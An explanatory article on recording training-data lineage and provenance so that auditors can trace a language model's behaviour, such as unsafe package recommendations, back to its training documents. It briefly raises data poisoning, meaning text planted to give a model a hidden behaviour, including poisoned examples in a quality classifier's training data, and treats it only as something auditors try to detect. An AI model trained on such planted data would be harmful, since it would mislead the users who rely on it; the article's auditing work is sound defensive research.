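# Training data lineage for auditing AI models and tracing their behaviour

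## What a training data audit asks

In machine learning, data lineage is the record that links each example in a model's training data to its sources, the operations that changed it, and the training steps that used it. The idea comes from data engineering, where companies keep such records so that someone who finds a wrong figure in a report can trace it to the table and program that produced it. Tracing is harder with language models because a finished model is a very large file of numbers, and, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, those numbers by default have no link to the text that shaped them.

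Usage of "lineage" varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "lineage" for what happened to a piece of data and "provenance" for the wider record of who created it, under what authority and with what rights. An auditor needs both kinds of information about the same document, so it makes sense to keep them in one record.

An investigator who suspects data poisoning, where someone plants text in the training set to give the model a harmful or hidden behaviour, wants to find that text and whoever supplied it. A developer whose model behaves oddly wants to know which training data caused the behaviour. A regulator may want a company to show what data it trained its model on.

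### From web page to language model

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its Olmo models with the data and code behind them, which makes the process unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything that a classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Three passes of deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduced these to 9.7 billion. The first removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining pages. The second looked for near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. The third cut long passages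 that recurred from page to page.

The team sorted these into 480 bins by topic and quality and decided how much of each to use, a step called mixing. To help set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and compared the results. They used some material more than once, including 137 billion tokens of GitHub code (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They repeated this code roughly three times, so it made up 409 billion of the about 6 trillion tokens in the final mix.

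Pretraining turns the mix into a model. A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, its parameters, and in pretraining it has to predict each token from the ones before. The loss measures how badly it does. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient, for any example, is the direction and size of the change in the parameters that would most quickly raise the loss on it. Training goes the opposite way, in steps, each of which uses a batch of examples together. In its simplest form a step is:

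new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small models of 124 million parameters for 9,536 steps, using 256 rows of 1,024 tokens at each step. Swapping one row of a batch for another changed that batch's gradient by about 2% of its size. The next step started from the updated parameters and used 256 new rows. After thousands of steps, each parameter is the result of many small changes from rows across the corpus, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters which row contributed what. In a database, by contrast, the operations determine exactly which input records an output depends on.

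Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. Many add midtraining, a shorter phase on more specialised data. For Olmo 3, this phase used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training follows, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that its dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. In post-training, Olmo 3 first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and finally attempted tasks while training made its higher-scoring attempts more likely (reinforcement learning). Other models wrote some of these examples, so the source of a training document may be another model.

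### An unsafe recommendation

Suppose a company's coding assistant keeps telling users who ask for Python code to fetch a web page that they should install a popular package, but in an old release with a published security flaw. An auditor has to find out why the assistant recommends that release.

The case is realistic. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each library. Depending on the model, the answers to between 36.7% and 55.7% of tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability. The models also tended to choose the same versions. The package `requests`, which Python programmers use to fetch web pages, has more than 50 published versions, but three times out of four the models chose 2.31.0, which is vulnerable.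 The assistant probably won't catch this itself, since *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found no built-in mechanism for checking that a recommended library is valid or safe.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because an older release has had years to accumulate in documentation and configuration files. The typical version a model chose was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain a model on different data to test it, and an auditor looking at one assistant has others to consider. Someone might have planted pages that promote the flawed release, or a small set of fine-tuning answers might have taught the assistant to choose it. The cause might also be outside training, in the instructions and reference documents that the company sends to the assistant with each request.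 This last possibility is worth ruling out first, because text in the prompt can change this behaviour considerably. When the researchers supplied a list of safer versions, the share of affected tasks fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%.

Suppose the auditor suspects one web page, a tutorial with instructions to install the flawed release. Three questions about it are easily confused: whether it was in the training data, where it came from and how the developer processed it before training, and whether it changed what the assistant recommends. With a good record, the auditor can answer the first two. The third can't be answered from the record because it depends on a comparison with a model trained without the tutorial, and nobody has trained that model.

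### Was the document in the training data?

With a complete record, an auditor can look up whether a model was trained on a particular tutorial, but a search for the tutorial's original address can miss it. Deduplication may have dropped that page and kept an identical copy from another site, in which case the search finds nothing even though the model was trained on the same text. Finding the tutorial among the collected pages doesn't prove that it was used either, because many collected pages are left out of the final training mix. Of the 9.7 billion cleaned web documents behind Olmo 3, only 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix.

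If the developer kept the training text, the auditor can search that too. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built an index of 4.6 trillion training tokens, sorted so that a program can quickly find the longest stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the corpus. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. But exact matching is sensitive to small edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming identifiers in code, such as variables, breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

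Outsiders often have neither the record nor the corpus, but they can run a membership test on the finished model. The test looks for signs that the model trained on a document, typically a suspiciously high probability for the document's text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a test works under nearly ideal conditions. They re-ran the 50-billion-token midtraining of a small Allen Institute model, OLMo 2 1B, with some of its data replaced. From each of 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, they included one at random. They then compared the resulting model with the one from the institute's own run, which used the same data apart from the replacements. Real investigators don't have such a comparison model. Even with it, and with a single threshold for all documents, the test caught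 only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once, while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out. If one candidate in 500 had really been in the data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Without a comparison model, no test caught more than 1.6%.

Membership tests work better on short, formulaic posts and on documents repeated many times in training, and much better on collections of documents. With the same ideal comparison, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. The pairs have to be closely matched, because training on some arXiv papers also raised the probability the model assigned to arXiv papers outside its training data. This shared rise was nearly twice as large as the extra rise from training on a particular paper. Someone who compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of them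 in the training data, would wrongly conclude more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers.

### Where did it come from, and what happened to it?

For the tutorial, a full answer would give the address and date of the crawl, any licence, the filters it passed, the copies that the developer discarded in its favour, how many times the mix repeated it, and the training steps whose batches contained it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated, tamper-evident log that covers much of this and also records who approved each dataset and each exception. The training steps can be listed for OLMo because a fixed random seed determines the order in which training reads the data. Banaei and colleagues used this to reconstruct the original sequence and put their documents at chosen places in it.

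Datasheets and model cards, two common kinds of dataset summary, describe a dataset or model at one moment, which is why Ojewale and colleagues call them snapshots. The summary table for Olmo 3 lists web pages as 76.1% of the pretraining mix and GitHub code as 6.9%. These figures are useful for comparing models but don't help anyone find a particular tutorial in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues also released the underlying documents, although their published mix is a reconstruction of what the training run sampled.

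Labels that mark a model's output as AI-made, such as watermarks, are also easy to confuse with lineage. A watermark on the assistant's code could show that the assistant wrote it, but not what data trained the assistant. Such labels are relevant to lineage only when a developer collects AI-written text to train another model, because they can then help identify where that text came from.

### Did it change what the model does?

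The auditor is now asking about a counterfactual effect: the change in the model that would follow if the developer removed some training data and ran training again. For the tutorial it is

effect = P(unsafe release, after training with the tutorial) − P(unsafe release, after training without it)

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends the release, averaged over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters.

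*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates an example's influence on the model's predictions for that same example from its "cross-influence" on predictions for others. An auditor cares about cross-influence, such as a tutorial's effect on the code a model writes for a user. Membership tests concern the first kind of influence. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) frames them as measuring how including a data point in training changes the model's output on that point. A strong test result would therefore suggest that the model memorized the tutorial, but would not show whether the tutorial changed its advice to users. A word-for-word match between an output and the training data doesn't show this either, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading their matches as causes. Some outputs may have no match in the training data. In the study by Wang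 and colleagues, six models recommended a numpy version released after their reported knowledge cutoffs, presumably by extending the pattern of earlier version numbers.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tests the effect of training data directly, by training one model on the full data and another on what remains after filtering out every example with a chosen property. This is expensive at full scale. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, and removing pretraining data means repeating most of that work. This expense is why there is interest in training data attribution, which estimates the effect of particular data, often without retraining, through methods such as influence functions.

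Speck and Shepard could run the experiment because their models were tiny. They trained 32 models in eight sets of four. The runs in each set were bit-for-bit identical until step 200, when three of them each received a row containing a different short passage and the fourth continued with the original data. Two of the passages were fluent prose. Fifty steps later, in all eight sets, the model that had been trained on one of these predicted it better than the model trained on the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. The lineage of such a passage would give its exact row and step, but would not show whether it had affected the finished model's predictions.

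The result calls for caution because, for one of the two passages, the final measurement was too noisy to have reliably detected an effect even as large as the early one. A single exposure near the start of training is also about the weakest case one could choose. Banaei and colleagues averaged over thousands of documents and found that the effect of one exposure during midtraining did survive to the end. For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tried.

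Repetition also matters for the tutorial. If ten thousand pages recommend the same release, deleting one will probably have no measurable effect, so an auditor who tested the pages one at a time could clear them all even though together they caused the problem. Removing or scoring a group usually makes more sense, such as every page that names the release or everything from one website.

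## Recording how a training corpus was made

An auditor can find out what happened to the tutorial before training only if the developer kept a record while building the corpus. Database researchers have worked on a version of this problem, called database provenance, for more than two decades. They use the operations that produced a table to work out which input records each output record depends on, and how. Their methods give exact answers for many of the steps between a web crawl and a training corpus. Some common steps don't fit these methods well, and for those the developer has to store extra information.

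### Two copies and a licence

Suppose a crawler collects the tutorial twice, once from its author's blog and once from a site that republished it. The developer keeps a table of pages with columns for the address, licence and text. Row a holds the blog's copy and row b holds the republished copy, and they differ only in their address. A second table lists the licences the developer accepts, and its row r holds the licence that both copies carry.

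Deduplication drops the address column and merges the two rows, which are now identical. The developer then runs a join, which pairs rows from two tables when they have the same value in a chosen column, here the licence. The text's licence matches the one in row r, so the join keeps the text.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) describes a way to track which input rows produced each result of a database query. Each input row gets its own symbol. Merging rows adds their symbols, because any one of the rows would have been enough to produce the result, while joining rows multiplies their symbols, because the result needs all of them.

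after deduplication: a + b

after the licence check: (a + b) · r

The second expression is the text's provenance polynomial. It expands to a·r + b·r, so the text can be derived in two ways, one from each copy, and both require the licence row.

The symbols form a semiring, a system that follows the rules of school algebra without subtraction or division. Here, 0 marks a row as absent and 1 marks it as present. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rules for rearranging database queries hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a semiring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For the tutorial, a developer who checks licences before removing duplicates therefore gets a·r + b·r, the same polynomial as one who removes duplicates first.

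Several older and less detailed kinds of provenance follow from it. In database research, "lineage" means only the set of all input rows that contributed, here {a, b, r}. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) point out in *Provenance in Databases* that this set doesn't show which rows have to be present together. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, introduced why-provenance, which lists combinations of rows that are each enough to produce the output. For the tutorial these are {{a, r}, {b, r}}.

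The polynomial itself is how-provenance, and it also counts derivations and repeated uses of a row. In an example from Green and colleagues, two output rows have the same two contributors, x and y. The first row's polynomial is 2x² + xy, meaning that two derivations use x twice and a third uses x and y. The second row's is 2y² + xy. If someone deletes x because it is unreliable, the first row disappears and the second survives. Nobody could predict this difference from the set {x, y}, which is the same for both rows.

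Buneman and colleagues also defined where-provenance, which traces a value to the cells it was copied from. For the tutorial's text, these are the text cells of a and b. Where-provenance omits row r because it supplied none of the words, even though the text would not be in the corpus without it. Someone investigating a copied passage would want where-provenance, and someone checking the effect of a withdrawn licence would want why-provenance or the polynomial.

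### What survives a deletion

If the blog's author asks the developer to remove the tutorial, the developer sets a to 0 and the other symbols to 1. The result is (0 + 1) · 1 = 1, so the text stays in the corpus because of the second copy. If the developer instead finds that the licence doesn't permit training and deletes row r, the result is (1 + 1) · 0 = 0 and the text is removed. Green and colleagues intended this use from the start. They were working on ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between separate databases, and needed to pass deletions along and apply rules about whom to trust.

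An auditor can use the same polynomial to answer other questions without rerunning the pipeline. Setting every symbol to 1 and doing ordinary arithmetic gives 2, the number of copies that deduplication merged. An auditor who doubts the licence notices can assign each one a probability of being genuine. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the notice on the blog and 0.5 for the one on the other site, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The plus sign has to mean "or" here, because adding the two probabilities would give 1.1.

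These answers concern the corpus and not the assistant's recommendations, because gradient descent doesn't combine documents by these two operations.

Polynomials also depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows, although one query contains a redundant join. An output row has the polynomial t under the simpler query and t² + t·t′ under the other, where t′ is a row that isn't needed to produce the output. An auditor comparing two pipelines should therefore look at the smallest combinations of rows that are sufficient to produce an output row. Buneman and colleagues showed that these combinations are the same for all equivalent queries.

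### From tables to a web corpus

Much of corpus preparation fits this algebra easily. Pooling two crawls is addition. A length filter multiplies a page's symbol by 1 if the page passes and by 0 if it fails. When a developer uses a document with symbol a three times in the mix, as happened with much of the code in Olmo 3, the document's polynomial becomes 3a.

Blocklists need an extra operation, because a page stays only if its address is absent from a list. Researchers have added a limited form of subtraction, called monus and written ⊖. With yes-or-no annotations, a ⊖ l means "a is present and l is not". But a page that matches nothing on the blocklist keeps the plain annotation a, so auditors can't tell from its polynomial which version of the list the developer used, or whether the developer used one at all.

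Deduplication is also less simple in practice than in the example. Developers usually keep one copy whole, with its address and date, and throw the others away. If the rule is to keep the first copy seen, and the crawler saw a first, the two versions have different conditions:

the blog's version is in the corpus if: a · r

the other version is in the corpus if: (b ⊖ a) · r

Deleting document a now brings in the version from the other site. Only the address changes if the two are exact copies, but if they are near-copies the wording changes too, so a deletion request can add new text to the corpus.

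Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, cover this rule with a function called PICKFIRST. They prove that a program can compute the provenance of conditions on the first value in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows. Their proof relies on two extra laws, that adding an alternative to something already certain changes nothing (1 + a = 1) and that multiplication distributes over monus. Provenance polynomials obey neither law, so a developer who wants exact answers about "keep the first copy" would instead store yes-or-no formulas, which obey both. These formulas are built from "and", "or" and "not", and don't record how many copies there were.

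Frequency thresholds are the main subject of their work. HAVING is the part of the database language SQL that sets a condition on a whole group of rows, such as a minimum count. Suppose a filter keeps a code snippet only if at least two pages contain it, and three pages do: x₁, x₂ and x₃. Sen and colleagues consider every subset of pages that might have been present and keep the subsets that pass the test, which are the three pairs and the full set of three. Combining these and simplifying gives

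(x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)

so the snippet survives the loss of any one page but not of two.

For a fixed minimum count, this also takes polynomial time, but the formulas can be enormous. If 10,000 pages contain the snippet and the threshold is five, about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations of five pages are sufficient. The paper's experiments used much smaller groups, with at most 13 detected objects per image in a database of 239,377 images. Computing the provenance took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds at every threshold tested. An older method, which joins the table to itself once for each required object, was faster at low thresholds but up to 106 times slower at a minimum of 15. For a web corpus, it would make more sense to store the threshold and the list of pages, and expand the formula only if someone needs it.

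Rules that limit how often text can appear are harder for an investigator to deal with. Olmo 3's final deduplication pass cut long passages that recurred across pages. Under a rule like this, removing some pages can bring a passage back, because it may no longer recur often enough to be cut. To predict that, the developer would need a record of the text the rule removed as well as the text it kept.

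#### Filters that are trained models

A quality classifier filters pages by scoring each one and comparing the score with a cutoff. If the developer stores the score, the cutoff and the exact version of the classifier, an auditor can confirm the decision by running the classifier again.

But the classifier also learned from data. Someone could have planted examples in its training set to make it favour certain pages, and the page's polynomial wouldn't show this. Adding a symbol c for the classifier, to get (a + b)·r·c, helps only a little. Setting c to 0 deletes every page that passed the filter, but it doesn't show which pages a classifier trained on different examples would have chosen. Finding that out requires training another classifier and filtering again. The record can at least link the classifier to a record of its training data.

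Rankings cause a related problem. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all pages, whether the tutorial stays depends on the score of every other page in the collection. Its exact provenance then involves billions of symbols, although the cutoff score is usually enough to explain why it was kept or removed.

#### Splitting and packing

Before training, software splits documents into tokens and packs them into rows of equal length. A document of 2,500 tokens that starts 500 tokens into a row of 1,024 fills the remaining 524 tokens of that row, all 1,024 of the next and 952 of a third. The rest of the third row goes to another document.

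Where-provenance suits this well. For each stretch of a row, the developer stores the source document and the positions of the stretch's first and last tokens. How-provenance works less well because the exact contents of the third row depend on both documents, so the algebra multiplies their symbols, and deleting either document removes the whole row. A real packing program would instead close the gap and move later text forward, which could change every row after it. The developer can therefore rely on the stored positions to find the row that contained the tutorial, but has to rerun the packing program with the same random seed to learn what the rows would have looked like without it.

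### Text that other models wrote

Suppose the developer gives the tutorial, a, to another model, M, with a prompt, p, asking for a programming exercise and a solution. The new document depends on all three, so its provenance is a·p·M. Unlike a web page, M has its own training corpus, and the exercise may contain material from that corpus that is in neither the tutorial nor the prompt.

Training on model-generated text can make it harder to find the cause of the unsafe recommendation. Suppose the developer removes every web page that mentions the flawed release, then trains on exercises written by a model that habitually recommends it. The new model learns the recommendation from the solutions to those exercises. An auditor who searches the corpus for the original tutorial won't find it, and the only clue to the source is the name of the generating model. A new model can also pick up traits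 of the generating model from text that seems unrelated to them.

The record for a synthetic document has to identify the exact model that generated it and link to that model's data lineage, which becomes part of the document's own. A product name is too vague, since a company can change the model behind it. The developer should also keep the prompt, any documents supplied with it, the sampling settings and the date. If the generating model was trained on an older model's output, its lineage links to the older model's record as well.

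The document inherits everything that M trained on, possibly trillions of tokens, with no indication of which tokens affected the exercise. Setting one of M's training pages to 0 doesn't help, because the algebra can't predict what M would have written without that page. Still, a broad record is much better than none. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on generated text adds a second layer of uncertainty about unknown sources, and that it can pass on proprietary data which the first model took in by accident. They raise similar concerns about using language models to label and filter data, so it would be sensible to name those models too.

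### Formats and software

The most widely used vocabulary for such records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a standard in 2013. Its basic types are entities (such as a document), activities (such as a deduplication run) and agents (the people or programs responsible), and standard relations connect them. For the tutorial, the deduplication run *used* rows a and b, and the merged text *wasGeneratedBy* that run and *wasDerivedFrom* both rows.

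*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) applies PROV to individual cells in tables prepared for machine learning, and uses the relation *wasInvalidatedBy* to show which operation deleted something. The software compares a table before and after each step and infers the type of operation from the changes. It can therefore record a previously unseen step, such as a new filter, as long as the changes follow a known pattern. However, it works only on tables, and a text corpus would need finer detail than one cell per document.

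PROV's *used* relation can link a filtering run to a list that matched nothing, which fills the gap exposed by the blocklist example. But PROV's basic relations would show only that the final text derives from a, b and r, not that either a or b would have been enough. A developer who wants to predict the effects of deletions also needs the polynomial.

ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension, calculates such expressions automatically. It gives each input row a random 128-bit identifier and rewrites ordinary queries so that they also combine the identifiers (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, *ProvSQL*, 2025). It stores the result as a circuit, a network with one node for each input row and each operation, and so avoids writing out long polynomials. Users can later evaluate the circuit as a count, a list of sufficient combinations or a probability. Where-provenance requires separate treatment because it doesn't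 fit the semiring framework.

On test databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, queries generally took two to three times as long with ProvSQL's provenance tracking as without it, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the data grew. Queries with many totals and averages were harder, and one that calculated eight of them over the largest table ran out of memory on databases above 2 gigabytes. ProvSQL covers only part of SQL and returns an error for queries it doesn't support, which is safer for an auditor than a record with unmarked gaps.

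Most machine learning teams record much less detail. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied records from 3,000 pipelines at Google, which trained more than 450,000 models in about four months. A system called ML Metadata had automatically logged 7.7 million runs of pipeline steps and 20 million inputs and outputs. One input might be a whole day of user activity, so the log could link a model to Tuesday's data but not to a single record within it. Only about one retraining in four led to a deployed model. Xin and colleagues showed that Google could also use the logs to predict which runs would be wasted, and so avoid up to half of the wasted computation.

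Other tools convert existing experiment logs to PROV. *MLflow2PROV* (Schlegel and Sattler, 2023) extracts a single PROV graph from MLflow, a popular program for tracking the settings and results of training runs, and Git, which stores the history of a project's code. *yProv4ML* (2025) criticises tools like MLflow for using proprietary formats and paying little attention to lineage, and presents a tool that records training runs directly in a PROV format. Converting a log doesn't add detail to it, so if a team logged only the name of a dataset, the resulting graph has one entity for the whole dataset and no separate entity for the tutorial inside it.

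### How much detail is affordable

The right level of detail depends on what an auditor will need to look up, but storage is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The table gives rough storage estimates for a corpus of ten billion documents averaging 600 tokens each, or 6 trillion tokens. The estimates assume 50 million websites and 200 bytes per website or document, enough for an identifier, an address, a date, a licence and a few filter scores. For token spans, they assume rows of 1,024 tokens and 32 bytes per span.

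| Level of detail | What an auditor can look up | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Whether the developer used a particular crawl or purchased collection | Under 1 megabyte |
| Source | Whether anything came from a particular website or generating model | 10 gigabytes |
| Document | Whether the tutorial stayed in, and which filters it passed | 2 terabytes |
| Token span | Which training row contained which part of the tutorial | A further 0.5 terabytes |

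Recording discarded copies takes additional storage. In Olmo 3, about four web pages entered deduplication for every one that came out. At that rate, ten billion surviving documents would leave 30 billion discarded ones. Using 32 bytes to identify each discarded document and the copy that replaced it would add about 1 terabyte, bringing the total to roughly 3.5 terabytes.

Hohensinner and colleagues give the size of FineWeb, a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, as 44 terabytes. At that rate, the text of this imaginary corpus would take up about 18 terabytes, and the record would be about a fifth of that size. A full circuit in the style of ProvSQL would be larger than the record, at about 5 terabytes with ten recorded operations per document and 48 bytes per node. Token spans take little space because neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document. Giving every token its own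 128-bit identifier would take 96 terabytes, more than five times the size of the text.

These figures leave out indexes, backups and the work of collecting the information, which is probably the larger burden. Each filter has to pass identifiers along when it rewrites, splits or merges text, and a developer who didn't arrange this beforehand may have to run the whole pipeline again. The corpus is more than a thousand times larger than the biggest database in the ProvSQL tests, so a developer would need to show that such software works at this scale.

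Of the four levels, the document level seems the most useful minimum for investigations. Without document-level records, an auditor who suspects the tutorial can find out that the developer used a particular crawl or website, but not whether the tutorial survived the filters. Web pages change and old versions disappear, so besides the address, the developer needs to keep either the text or a hash, a short value calculated from the text that can confirm whether someone else's copy is identical.

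### What developers publish

Ettinger and colleagues released both Olmo 3's training mixes and the larger pools of cleaned text they drew them from. The pools contain 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for a later phase that trains the model on long documents. By comparing the pools with the mixes, an auditor can see whether the tutorial passed cleaning but was left out of the final mix. They also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after it trained on a particular part of the data.

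Most published information is far less detailed, especially about licences. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found licences missing from more than 70% of entries across popular dataset-hosting sites. In the example of the two copies, the developer would often have no licence to look up in the table that contains row r.

Nierbeck and Goodyear work on Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that gives developers a common, machine-readable format for recording how a training corpus was made. One type of record describes a dataset's origin, licence and the organisations that have handled it. The project tested this type on the DFM Mímir corpus from Danish Foundation Models. A newer type lists the datasets used to train a model, links to their records, and gives the number of tokens from each and its share of the total. The developer must also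 mark the list as complete, partial or undisclosed.

The format makes claims from different developers easier to compare and check, but it doesn't establish whether they are true. Auditors need other evidence that a record is complete and unaltered. Sourcelume records describe whole datasets rather than individual documents, so an auditor could use one to learn that the coding assistant trained on a certain web corpus, but would need that corpus's own document records to look for the tutorial.

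Developers of closed models disclose much less. Hohensinner and colleagues report that the major companies keep the data origins and training processes of their flagship models secret for commercial reasons. According to Nierbeck and Goodyear, any disclosure by model producers is usually a paragraph in a paper, a model card or a PDF that outsiders can't check. Open projects that train on text from closed models can publish every prompt and generated document, but they can only list the generating model's training data as "undisclosed".

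## Following provenance into the training computation

A good corpus record can show which batch contained the tutorial, but it stops when training begins. Training is also a series of operations on data, mostly multiplication and addition, so database provenance could in principle continue through it to the finished model. Researchers have done this for simple models, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small approximations. But even an exact record of what the tutorial contributed to each step wouldn't directly tell an auditor how the model would have differed without it.

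### Gradient descent as a query

SQL allows recursive queries, which take their own output as input. Gradient descent works the same way, since each step computes new parameters from the training data and the previous step's parameters. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) describes a database engine that trains models with recursive queries and records provenance during training.

One of their examples predicts whether a bank will approve a loan. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a customer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The training table has one row for each fact about each customer, such as "customer 1, age, 46". At every step, the query does three things:

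1. It joins the table with the current weights and calculates a prediction for each customer.
2. It subtracts the correct answer (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) from the prediction and multiplies the difference by the value in the row. This gives the row's contribution to the gradient.
3. It adds up the contributions to each weight and moves the weight against their average.

An ordinary training run keeps only the new weights. For each step, ProvQML also keeps "local" provenance: each customer's prediction, each row's contribution to the gradient, and the total of those contributions for each weight. "Global" provenance is the sequence of these records over all steps, so an analyst can trace a weight back through every update.

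Customer 1 is 46, and the correct answer for this customer is 1 (approval). With every weight starting at 0.01, the model already gives approval a probability of almost 1, so this customer contributes only about −0.0000005 to the first gradient for age. If the correct answer had been 0, the contribution would have been about 46.

The full history grows by the size of the training table at every step, so training on 52,000 rows for 100 steps produces 5.2 million provenance rows. To limit memory use, ProvQML joins the training data only with the latest weights. It also drops each step's record from memory after adding it to the history. Spark, the distributed computing system ProvQML runs on, can rebuild the record on request. According to Akinwale and Lee's analysis, this keeps memory use to about twice the size of the training table, regardless of the number of steps.

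The experiments covered linear, lasso, ridge and logistic regression and support vector machines, all much simpler than neural networks, using data about incomes, bike rentals, spam emails and spam web pages. The web dataset was the largest, with 350,000 pages and 29 million table rows, and memory was still a problem with it. On a cluster of seven machines, logistic regression completed 100 steps with a quarter of the data but not with larger shares.

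To measure the overhead, Akinwale and Lee compared ProvQML with Radlog, an engine that trains the same models without provenance. ProvQML took up to five times as long. In the worst case, logistic regression on 4,600 emails, it took 272.8 seconds against Radlog's 54. They couldn't get Radlog to work on their cluster, so this comparison covers only the two smaller datasets on one machine. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the engines.

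### Updating a model after a deletion

An older system uses stored provenance to work out what a model would have been without some of its training examples. In Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, each example has a symbol, as in a provenance polynomial, but the polynomials now multiply lists of numbers. With four examples p, q, r and s, a model's parameters w might be

w = p²q · u + qr⁴ · v + ps · z

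where u, v and z are the parts of the parameters that came from each combination of examples. Deleting r removes the middle term and leaves w = u + z.

Nobody would want to write out such an expression for thousands of steps, so PrIU works through training one step at a time. For linear regression with a single feature x and a target y, and leaving out a term that keeps parameters small, a step is:

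new w = w − (2 × learning rate ÷ batch size) × (w × sum of x² − sum of xy)

PrIU stores the two sums for each batch during the original training. After a deletion, it subtracts the deleted examples from the sums, reduces the batch size to match, and reruns all the steps. This saves time because PrIU doesn't have to reprocess the remaining examples. With many features, the sums become large tables of numbers, so PrIU compresses them, which slightly reduces accuracy.

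Logistic regression is harder because its gradient contains a nonlinear function. PrIU approximates this function with a million line segments and records which segment each example used at each training step. Deleting examples changes the path the parameters take during training, so some of the recorded segments will be slightly wrong, but Wu and colleagues proved that the resulting error is small if the share of deleted examples is small.

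With less than 1% of the examples deleted, PrIU was up to about 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and about 23 times faster for logistic regression. It was only 2.6 times faster on small images with 3,072 features each, and 10% faster on a text dataset in which most values were zero. Even with a fifth of the data deleted, the updated models were as accurate as retrained ones. An influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of a deletion without rerunning the training steps, was up to ten times faster than PrIU, but on one dataset its accuracy was 37%, compared with 49% for PrIU and for retraining.

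The timings don't include the time spent collecting provenance during the original training, so PrIU is most useful to someone who wants to test many deletions. PrIU can also need a lot of memory, and on the image dataset it used more than 30 times as much as retraining.

### Contribution and effect

Subtracting a deleted example's total contribution from the finished model gives the wrong answer, even though it would be easier. We can see why in a very small model.

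Suppose the model is a single number, trained to be close to two targets, 1 and 3. The loss for each target is half the squared distance between the number and the target, so the gradient is the number minus the target. The number starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses the average of the two gradients.

| Step | Number before | Added by target 1 | Added by target 3 | Number after |
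|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This history is complete and exact. Target 1 contributed +0.25 of the final 1.5, so subtracting its contribution gives 1.25. But retraining with target 3 alone gives 1.5 after the first step and 2.25 after the second. Removing target 1 therefore raises the result by 0.75, although its recorded contribution was positive.

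The change of direction comes from averaging. Target 1 pulled the number up, but it also took half the weight in each batch, and target 3 pulls the number up more when it has all the weight. Doubling target 3's recorded contributions to correct for this gives 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, which is still wrong because the second gradient depends on the result of the first step. In the original run, the number was 1 after the first step, a distance of 2 from target 3. In the new run it is 1.5, so the distance is only 1.5 and the second step is smaller than doubling predicts. Finding that step requires calculating a new gradient, which the original history doesn't contain.

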